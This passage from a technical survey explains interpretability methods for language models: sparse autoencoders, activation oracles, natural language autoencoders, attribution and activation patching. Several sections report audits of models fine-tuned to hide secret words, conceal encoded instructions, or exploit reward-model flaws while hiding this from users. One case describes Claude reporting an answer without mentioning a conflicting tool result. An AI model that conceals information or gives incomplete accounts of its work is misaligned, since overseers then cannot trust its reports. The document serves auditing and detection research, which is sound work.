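A word's absence from the translation is weak evidence that the information is missing. In one experiment, the model read a question and then a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, the translations contained words like "adjective" at three positions in the passage. When it asked only for the next word, the translations contained no such words, but the model still supplied an adjective.

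### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder isn't limited to the model's vocabulary. Researchers train it on many activations from one layer to build a dictionary of directions, called features, and to rebuild each activation from a few of them:

```
h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + f_m d_m      (most of the f are zero)
```

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training doesn't name the features, so an analyst or a language model has to work out each name from the texts on which the feature is strongest.

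Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case in which a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to run code to solve it. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the prompt tokens of the problem, so the model had worked out the answer while processing the question. When it wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output.

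The dictionary can contain only what it learned from its training data, and its gaps are hard to predict. Training a good one for each layer also takes a lot of compute.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. A prompt for the oracle might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders for three recorded activations. After the oracle's second layer, software adds each recorded vector v to the oracle's own activation g at the matching placeholder:

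```
g′ = g + |g| × v / |v|
```

The formula scales v to the length of g, so that vectors from any layer enter at the same relative strength. The oracle then runs as usual and generates its answer.

The training data contained about a million examples of three tasks:

- Answer questions about a system prompt, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", from activations on the conversation.
- Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, based on seven existing classification datasets.
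- Predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones.

For Qwen3-8B, training took ten GPU-hours.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal information. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method. In Llama 3.3 70B models that follow an encoded instruction and conceal it, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Across four such auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier activation-based method, and on three of them they also matched or beat methods that only question the model.

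### Answering from a reconstructed prompt

An oracle can correctly answer a question about a prompt without detecting anything the model inferred from it. Different prompts produce different activations, so the oracle can in principle recover the prompt's text from them and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion. The analyst already has the prompt, so such an answer provides no new information.

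In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested that question on two earlier methods for describing activations in words. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt for a copy of the model that has had no further training. LIT trains the copy to answer questions from the activations of every token in a layer. The benchmark asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the question and the original prompt as text.

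| Average accuracy on six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Model given the prompt text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, whose average accuracy over the six kinds of fact was also 0.64. A high score on this benchmark therefore can't rule out that LIT works by reconstructing the text, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

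The describer can also supply facts that the target model never retrieved. If the prompt mentions a country, for example, the describer may correctly name the currency from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues built a task in which the two models had different knowledge, and the describer's answers often drew on its own knowledge instead of the target model's.

A useful test therefore needs an answer that neither the prompt nor the describer's knowledge supplies. The secret-word models meet this condition when the prompt contains no hints and the oracle has never seen the fine-tuned model. Researchers can also give the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt, which removes most of what the prompt contributes. Karvonen and colleagues used these differences on innocuous prompts to identify the subject of harmful fine-tuning,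 such as risky financial advice.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) changed the training data instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The new data raised the chance-adjusted score on AObench, their set of tests for oracles, from 0.244 to 0.310. The score rose to 0.435 when they also added five neighbouring layers as input, trained on text that the target model had written, and injected the activations more strongly. The data came from generated reasoning, so the gains may be smaller on prompts that users write.

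They also give practical advice that applies to any oracle:

- *Sample several answers.* On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained.
- *Score yes-or-no questions by AUROC.* Some oracles answer "no" to nearly everything. On a test for sycophancy, one had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83, because it still gave "yes" a higher probability in the right cases.
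- *Supply many tokens.* When asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation and 2.10 from the last 50.

For narrow questions a probe remains the better choice, because training oracles on specific tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes.

### A concept the oracle stops reporting

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under audit can make the oracle worse. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, trained oracles on the activations of these versions, and asked each oracle for the hidden word.

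| Oracle's training activations came from | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The figures are for models fine-tuned only on the word game, with hints allowed. Every oracle did worse on models that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences were smaller. The high score in the first row also needs some caution, because Bersia and Gaintseva recorded activations on the models' replies, and some replies contained hints from which any reader could have guessed the word.

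The drop to 35% is harder to explain away. When the oracle failed to name the word, a linear probe could still detect it in the oracle's own activations, so the information had entered the oracle but did not reach its answer. This may be because the word was present in every training example and never helped to tell one answer from another, so the oracle learned to ignore it. An oracle's failure to report something is weaker evidence of its absence than a negative result from a well-tested probe. An auditor can guard against such misses by using an oracle trained on the original model and checking it on a model with a known secret.

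### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows everything an activation contains. Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by having one model describe the activation and testing whether a second model can rebuild it from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both models from copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the explanation and outputs a vector.

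```
z    = explanation that the verbaliser samples for h
loss = average of | h − Reconstructor(z) |²

variance explained = 1 − loss / ( average of | h − mean activation |² )
```

If guessing the mean activation gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text up to a certain token and lists the features a language model would probably use to continue it. The researchers train the verbaliser to produce this list from the activation at that token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This warm start reaches a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4. Without it, some early runs degenerated into garbled text.
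2. The verbaliser writes explanations for new activations, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations with a small reconstruction error, and a penalty keeps it close to its style after the warm start. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression.

By the end of training, the variance explained was 0.6 to 0.8 in the Claude models. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs. Running the trained verbaliser is also slow, because it writes a few hundred tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

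### A rhyme planned at the newline

In one case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's explanation of the activation at the line break, a prompt token, already mentioned a rabbit several times.

To test whether this was a plan, they rewrote the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break alone:

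```
d  = Reconstructor(edited text) − Reconstructor(original text)
h′ = h + α × |h| × d / |d|
```

With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan.

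The experiment shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme. It is less clear that this activation represented a plan, since the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers took the explanation of the activation at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. But its behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the result seems impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

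Text inversion is a concern for this method too, because copying the prompt into the explanation would help the reconstructor. Explanations do sometimes quote the prompt word for word. They are shorter than the training texts, so they can't include all of the text, but this limit does little to prevent copying when the prompt is short.

Better evidence comes from models trained to hide information. One version of Haiku 3.5 had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, and to exploit those flaws while hiding this from users. At the template token "Assistant", the verbaliser's explanations mentioned reward-model flaws even for general prompts, and sometimes named the study. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so this information may have come from its own weights rather than the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language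 Autoencoders* removes that possibility by applying verbalisers for four original models to copies fine-tuned to conceal a word. The explanations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalisers had no access to the fine-tuned weights. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbaliser the difference between fine-tuned and original activations, and recovered the secret word for most of their models. Training the verbaliser further on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training.

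### Invented details

Explanations from these autoencoders contain many false statements about the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One language model split each explanation into separate claims and checked them against the prompt. Another model, given only the explanation, answered questions about the prompt's topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties.

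| Autoencoder for | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

An explanation can therefore describe the general content of a prompt well even though most of its individual claims fail the check. The last column may overstate how often explanations are wrong about the activation itself. For example, a correct statement that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported, because the prompt doesn't contain the plan.

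Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal allows inaccurate explanations. A good reconstruction shows that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, but the explanation may still describe the activation wrongly. For example, if the verbaliser names the same chronicle whenever a text concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to associate that name with Korean history, whether or not the chronicle appears in the text.

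The evidence on whether more training helps is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims for the Claude models stayed about the same as training continued. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, but explanations also became more useful for telling similar prompts apart. Training therefore added both real information and false detail.

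Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for themes rather than specifics, since claims about a text's theme are more often true. They also put more weight on a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a claim and measuring how much the reconstruction worsens gives some guidance too, because removing a true claim does more damage on average, but the result is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

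Lek and colleagues propose a different reward. With vectors of fixed length, the best possible reconstruction error depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. An explanation that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, so under the original reward it earns no more than an empty explanation. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise, along with the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the explanation helps because it rules out "up". In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of false claims. It still doesn't reward truth directly, so false claims that help reconstruction can survive.

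*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trains the target model itself so that its activations are easier to decode and claims about them are easier to verify. It judges each claim separately, by whether the claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. Training the target model could suit a developer who controls training, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to study a finished model.

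### Asking the model itself

A model can also answer questions about its own activations without an extra decoder. In the Jacobian lens study, researchers added the direction for "lightning" to every token of a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model named "lightning", and it also named the injected concept in most trials with other words.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel et al., November 2026) compared such self-reports with an outside probe. The open model OLMo 3 32B read nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." As it processed them, the researchers added the same vector, four times as long as a typical activation, to every token of one sentence. The prompt explained that an alteration might occur and asked which sentence it affected. The model's answer was the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest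 score at the last prompt token. The probe, a logistic regression, had to identify the sentence from the layer 24 activation at that same token. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training and layer of the injection (counted from 0) | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
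| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a weighted sum of the last prompt token's activations could already extract the location of the altered sentence, but the model could not report it. Even in the released model, moving the injection by six layers cut self-report accuracy by more than half. A model's wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that its activations lack the information.

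A right answer also doesn't show that the model can inspect its own computation. Before any training, the probe reached 37.2%. In a separate test with random weights, a larger injection and no question in the prompt, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% 256 tokens later. Attention spreads a large disturbance to later tokens even in an untrained network. A trained model may only need to learn to read this trace, which is a much narrower skill.

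The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it trained on 288 labelled trials while the model answered without examples. The probes could also be brittle, since in the random networks their accuracy on new sentences fell to about chance when the researchers removed the numbering. The injected vectors were far larger than anything in normal processing, so the results don't show how well a model could report the ordinary contents of an activation, such as the sense it has assigned to "bank".

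## Tracing an output back to prompt tokens

Probes and verbalisers describe what an activation contains, but the model may not use any of it. To find out what a particular output depended on, analysts trace it back to the input tokens or the activations that affected it, and the two are easy to confuse. In "Which river bank flooded?", changing the word "river" may change the reply completely, while changing the layer 20 activation at that position may do nothing, because attention heads in lower layers have already copied its information to "bank". A heat map over the prompt shows which tokens affected the output, but not which layers and positions carried their influence.

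In both cases the analyst has to express the output as a single number, usually the logit of one token or the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. The difference is better because changes that raise both logits equally don't affect it. For a longer reply, the number can be the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens.

### Scoring the input tokens

Three basic methods score each prompt token. Here x_i is the embedding of token i, f(x) is the chosen output number, and b is a baseline input, often all zeros.

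```
Gradient × input:      x_i · ∂f/∂x_i
Integrated gradients:  (x_i − b_i) · [ average of ∂f/∂x_i on the line from b to x ]
Deletion:              f(x) − f(x without token i)
```

Gradient times input takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole prompt. Integrated gradients repeats this at perhaps 16 or more points between the baseline and the real input, and its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two. Deletion needs one run per token. Removing a token shifts every later token by one position, so analysts often overwrite its embedding with zeros or substitute another word.

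These methods can disagree badly when a prompt contains repeated information. Suppose a prompt mentions "river" twice, and each mention supplies one unit of evidence for an answer about rivers. The answer's logit is the total evidence, capped at 1, so f = min(a + b, 1), where a and b are the evidence from the two mentions and both equal 1.

| Method | First "river" | Second "river" |
|---|---|---|
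| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion, one at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is zero because the logit has already reached its ceiling. Deleting one mention changes nothing because the other is enough to keep the logit there, although deleting both would lower it by 1. Integrated gradients gives the right total because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from zero. However, its scores depend heavily on the baseline and the path, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) points out.

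Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid unnatural inputs by treating the token as unknown instead of deleting it:

```
score(i) = log [ P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with token i unknown) ]
```

The denominator is the reply's average probability over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by how well each token fits the rest of the prompt. If "river" and "savings" are the only candidates and fit equally well, and the reply has probability 0.30 with "river" and 0.02 with "savings", the average is 0.16. The score for "river" is then log(0.30/0.16), or about 0.63. A negative score means that the reply would have been more likely with other words. In one prompt, Llama 3.2 1B gave a garbled answer about the Cassini space probe, and the second half of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative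 score. Based on the scores, "Passage" was replaced with "Sentence", and the model then gave a coherent answer. The method requires a sum over the whole vocabulary for each prompt token, and its only tests so far used seven prompts.

When many continuations are acceptable, as in translation, the logit of one token is a poor target. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, therefore measure how strongly each token can move the whole prediction. A gradient of the change in the distribution would be useless, because that change is at its minimum, zero, when the input is unaltered, and the gradient there is zero too. Instead they compute the direction v in which a small shift of the final vector y would alter the distribution most:

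```
F        = Wᵀ ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) W
v        = leading eigenvector of F
score(i) = length of  ∂(v · y)/∂x_i
```

Here W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of token probabilities. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. This score and a related one for the model's confidence outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations. Both scores measure sensitivity, or how much a small change to a token could alter the output, which is not quite the same as how much the token contributed.

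### Why attention weights are not enough

An attention map seems to show directly where the model takes its information from. But a head's output also depends on the values it reads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* splits that output by source position:

```
contribution of position j to position t  =  W_O × [ weight(t, j) × value(j) ]
```

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times its value vector, so a high weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If the first token has a weight of 0.7 but a value vector of length 0.1, the product has length 0.07. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 contributes a vector of length 0.3, over four times as long. Attention sinks are the extreme case, with high weights and value vectors close to zero.

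Even the corrected contribution is assigned to a position, which may hold information from other words. For example, a middle-layer head that attends to "bank" may be collecting information that the "bank" position took from "river" in an earlier layer. Later layers may also cancel what the head writes or not use it. Attention weights can still be a useful clue, and in some tests they do better than gradients.

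### Testing whether the scores are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model depends on. The usual tests remove tokens from the prompt based on their scores. Removing the top-scoring tokens should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should preserve it (sufficiency).

A popular "soft" version keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a serious flaw in this version. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, so it preserves the output better. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores ranked near the top.

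| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Sufficiency, uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing (a deletion method) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.36 but keeps the ranking the same. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve.

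With this control, random scores came last on average sufficiency in both models Huang and Chan tested, as they should, but no method clearly won. On comprehensiveness, random scores still matched or beat several real methods in both models. Grad-ELLM had the best comprehensiveness averages, but in one model BoolQ dominates the average because its values are several times larger than those of the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth in that model. On the dataset whose curves they discuss in detail, the methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half the text, so the methods may be poor at ranking the few most important words.

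The flaw affects how to read earlier comparisons. Pramanik and colleagues report a comprehensiveness score of 10.3 for HETA on one test where no rival exceeded 2.1, but they used the soft scores without this control. HETA's formula also includes the effect of masking each token, which gives it an advantage in a test based on masking. In a more direct test, they joined a story to a science passage that answers a question and checked whether the scores fell on the passage. The idea is good, but the results are hard to interpret. HETA's scores are non-negative and should add up to one, which would limit the result to 1, yet the reported values reach 5.10.

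In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) score prompt tokens with a method called LTP. LTP starts from the answer token's unembedding vector and carries that vector backwards through the layers. At each block, it combines the routes that carry content, such as attention values, with those that control the flow, such as queries and keys. A token's score is the dot product of the resulting vector with the token's embedding. The researchers tested LTP by keeping or removing a fixed number of top-ranked tokens, using the same number for every method they compared. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are given as the area under the curve for keeping the top tokens minus the area for removing them.

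| Higher is better | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient times input was barely better than chance on two of the three datasets, and mean attention beat integrated gradients on all three. Mean attention was almost as good as LTP when the answer was in one passage, but LTP led by a wide margin on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The test replaces embeddings with zeros, which do not occur in normal use, so part of every score reflects how the model responds to unusual input.

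### Scores that pile up at the end of the prompt

Attribution scores often concentrate on the most recent tokens. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) located the words that account for the top 60% of attribution when models predict the next word. The distribution of their positions peaked sharply at the end of the context in all the models, and at the beginning in most.

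Some of this is real, since the next word has to fit the grammar of the words just before it. But the attribution method can add its own bias. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared six attribution methods on two BERT-type classifiers and found that the methods favour certain positions and tokens, such as commas and full stops. In the older BERT model, the position bias was mostly towards the end of the input. The peak at the beginning may be related to attention sinks, since the only model without it was Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention.

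In a chat prompt, the most recent tokens belong to the template, so a heat map may highlight "assistant" and show little about the question. Comparing each token's score with the average at that position over many unrelated prompts helps identify tokens that stand out. Moving the key sentence to another part of the prompt is a stronger check, because the sentence's score should move with it.

### Activation patching

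Analysts swap activations between two runs to find the ones that affected the output. They need two prompts with the same number of tokens, different answers and as few other differences as possible. For example, the clean prompt could be "Which river bank flooded?" and the corrupted prompt "Which savings bank flooded?", with the metric m defined as the logit of "Danube" minus the logit of "Barclays".

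1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record m.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual and record m.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position of interest.

The recovery score shows how far each patch moves the output back towards the clean answer:

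```
recovery = [ m(patched) − m(corrupted) ] / [ m(clean) − m(corrupted) ]
```

With invented logits for a 32-layer model, the results might look like this:

| Run | "Danube" | "Barclays" | m | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 1.5 | 4.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Patch layer 2 at "savings" | 5.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.96 |
| Patch layer 2 at "bank" | 1.7 | 4.4 | −2.7 | 0.04 |
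| Patch layer 12 at "savings" | 2.0 | 4.3 | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| Patch layer 12 at "bank" | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Patch layer 25 at the last prompt token | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.99 |

For layer 12 at "bank", the recovery is (2.1 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.73. The pattern suggests that the river sense starts at the word that introduces it, moves to "bank" by layer 12, and reaches the last prompt token by layer 25.

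Some results are known in advance and make good checks of the code. Patching the embedding at "savings" must give a recovery of exactly 1, because it turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching the top layer at the last prompt token must also give 1, because that vector alone determines the next token, so a high recovery at the top right of the grid is expected. Patching any position before "savings" must give 0, because the causal mask makes those activations identical in both runs.

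Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. The results can differ if two positions carry the same information, because restoring either one may be enough to recover the answer, while corrupting only one may leave it intact.

A successful patch also doesn't show which part of the vector mattered, since the activation at "bank" holds more than the word's sense. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, patch only part of the vector. They rotate the activation space and split it into groups of coordinates. They train the rotation so that, within each group, every activation lies close to another activation, which tends to happen when the group holds one variable,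 such as the identity of the previous token. On five tests in GPT-2 Small, they used a Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the patching effect was in a few groups, with higher values meaning more concentration. It averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation.

### Attribution patching

Patching every cell of a ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 320 runs, and a long document takes far more. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the metric as a function of one activation h in the corrupted run and expands it around the corrupted value:

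```
d               = h_clean − h_corrupted
m(h_clean)      = m(h_corrupted) + d · ∂m/∂h + ½ dᵀ H d + ...
patching effect ≈ d · ∂m/∂h
```

The gradient is computed on the corrupted run. The estimate omits the term containing H, the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient times input is the same approximation at layer 0, with a zero vector as the replacement and the sign reversed.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes a lot between the two activations. Pramanik and colleagues use the function log(1 + eʰ) to show how a gradient can miss an effect. If a patch moves h from −6 to 4, the output rises by 4.02. The gradient at −6 is 0.0025, so the estimate is 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025. If the patch moves h from 4 to −6, the gradient at 4 is 0.98, so the estimate is −9.8, while the actual change is −4.02. The estimate is therefore risky for whole residual-stream vectors, which can differ a lot between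 prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe two common failures in *AtP\** (2024). A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token has almost no gradient with respect to its queries and keys, although a large change to them could redirect its attention. And when an activation raises the metric along one path and lowers it along another, the two gradients nearly cancel, so small errors determine the estimate.

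A sensible procedure is to shortlist activations with a fast method and then patch them exactly. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP, a fast method, with exact patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences that require the model to choose the right person's name. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. On questions about a passage, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

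### Attention blocking

While patching tests the contents of an activation, attention blocking tests whether the output depends on one position attending to another. The analyst sets the attention score from position t to position s to minus infinity before the softmax in chosen layers, so that weight becomes zero and the remaining weights grow to sum to one.

In the river-bank prompt, blocking attention from "bank" to "river" in every layer would stop "bank" from taking information directly from "river". If the reply stays the same, that information may have been unnecessary at "bank", or later tokens may have taken it from "river" themselves. Blocking attention to "river" from all later positions removes every path from "river" to the reply. Blocking only a few adjacent layers at a time also shows which layers transfer the information. Researchers have used this method to find the layers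 where models recall facts and where instructions take effect.

Blocking a link also shifts its attention to other tokens. Some of it may go to an attention sink and do little harm, but some may bring in information that the head would normally have ignored. Blocking the same number of links to irrelevant tokens gives a baseline for this disruption.

### Causal tracing and the dispute over editing

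Activation patching became widely known through work on factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle", until the model no longer gave the correct answer. Then they restored one clean activation at a time. They called this procedure causal tracing.

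Two regions brought the answer back. One was the last prompt token in late layers, as expected just before the prediction. The other was the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, where the MLP blocks had most of the effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLP blocks store facts about the subject. They then changed the model's answer by editing the weights of one of these blocks.

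Hase, Bansal and colleagues questioned that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For many facts, they measured the tracing effect and the success of an edit at each layer, and found almost no relationship between the two. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing found little effect. Tracing finds activations that carry the information in a particular run, while editing requires weights that can override it. Many layers have such weights, since every block adds to the same residual stream.

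The tracing results have held up better. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* summarises later studies that agree on the role of the last subject token. According to these studies, attention in earlier layers brings the relation, such as "is in downtown", to the last position, and the answer then arrives from several earlier positions. Recall now looks more distributed than the 2022 work suggested, with several mechanisms contributing to the same answer.

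### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that an activation matters, but not which earlier activations produced it. Attribution graphs are meant to map the whole path from prompt to output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They first train a replacement for the MLP blocks, similar to a sparse autoencoder, which computes the blocks' output from a small number of active features. For one prompt, the nodes of the graph are:

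- the embedding of each prompt token;
- each feature that is active at some layer and position;
- an error node at each layer and position, for the part of the MLP output that the features miss;
- the most likely output tokens.

An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To calculate it, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from this prompt. The path between two features is then linear, so the edge equals the strength of the source feature times a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has strength 2.0 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.6, it adds 1.2 to the input of the "say Austin" feature. The researchers then remove weak nodes and edges and group related features by hand.

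*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses this path.

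Because the method fixes the attention weights, it doesn't show why a head attended to "Dallas", which is often the interesting part. The error nodes also have no interpretation. Huang and Hahn add that such graphs are specific to one input and describe a modified model instead of the original. The Anthropic researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

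### When no single position is enough

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (May 2026) show how testing one activation at a time can go wrong. They prompted Llama 3.2 3B with five worked examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new word. The eight tasks included repeating a word, counting its letters and naming its antonym.

They first trained a simple probe to identify the task from one activation. At the last token of the examples, it was 100% accurate from layer 4 upwards. At the first token of the new word, it reached 83% at layer 12, where guessing would give 12.5%. To try to change the task, they then averaged activations over ten prompts for one task and wrote the average into the same position of a prompt for another. They counted a transfer if the model gave the correct output for the inserted task. The transfer rate was 0% at both positions,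 at all 28 layers.

Replacing many positions together worked for at least some tasks. These are the results at layer 8 when Cheng and Zhang inserted the uppercase task into prompts for repeating a word.

| Positions replaced | Transfer |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the last example | 0% |
| Inputs of all five examples | 0% |
| Outputs of all five examples | 94% |
| All tokens of all five examples | 96% |

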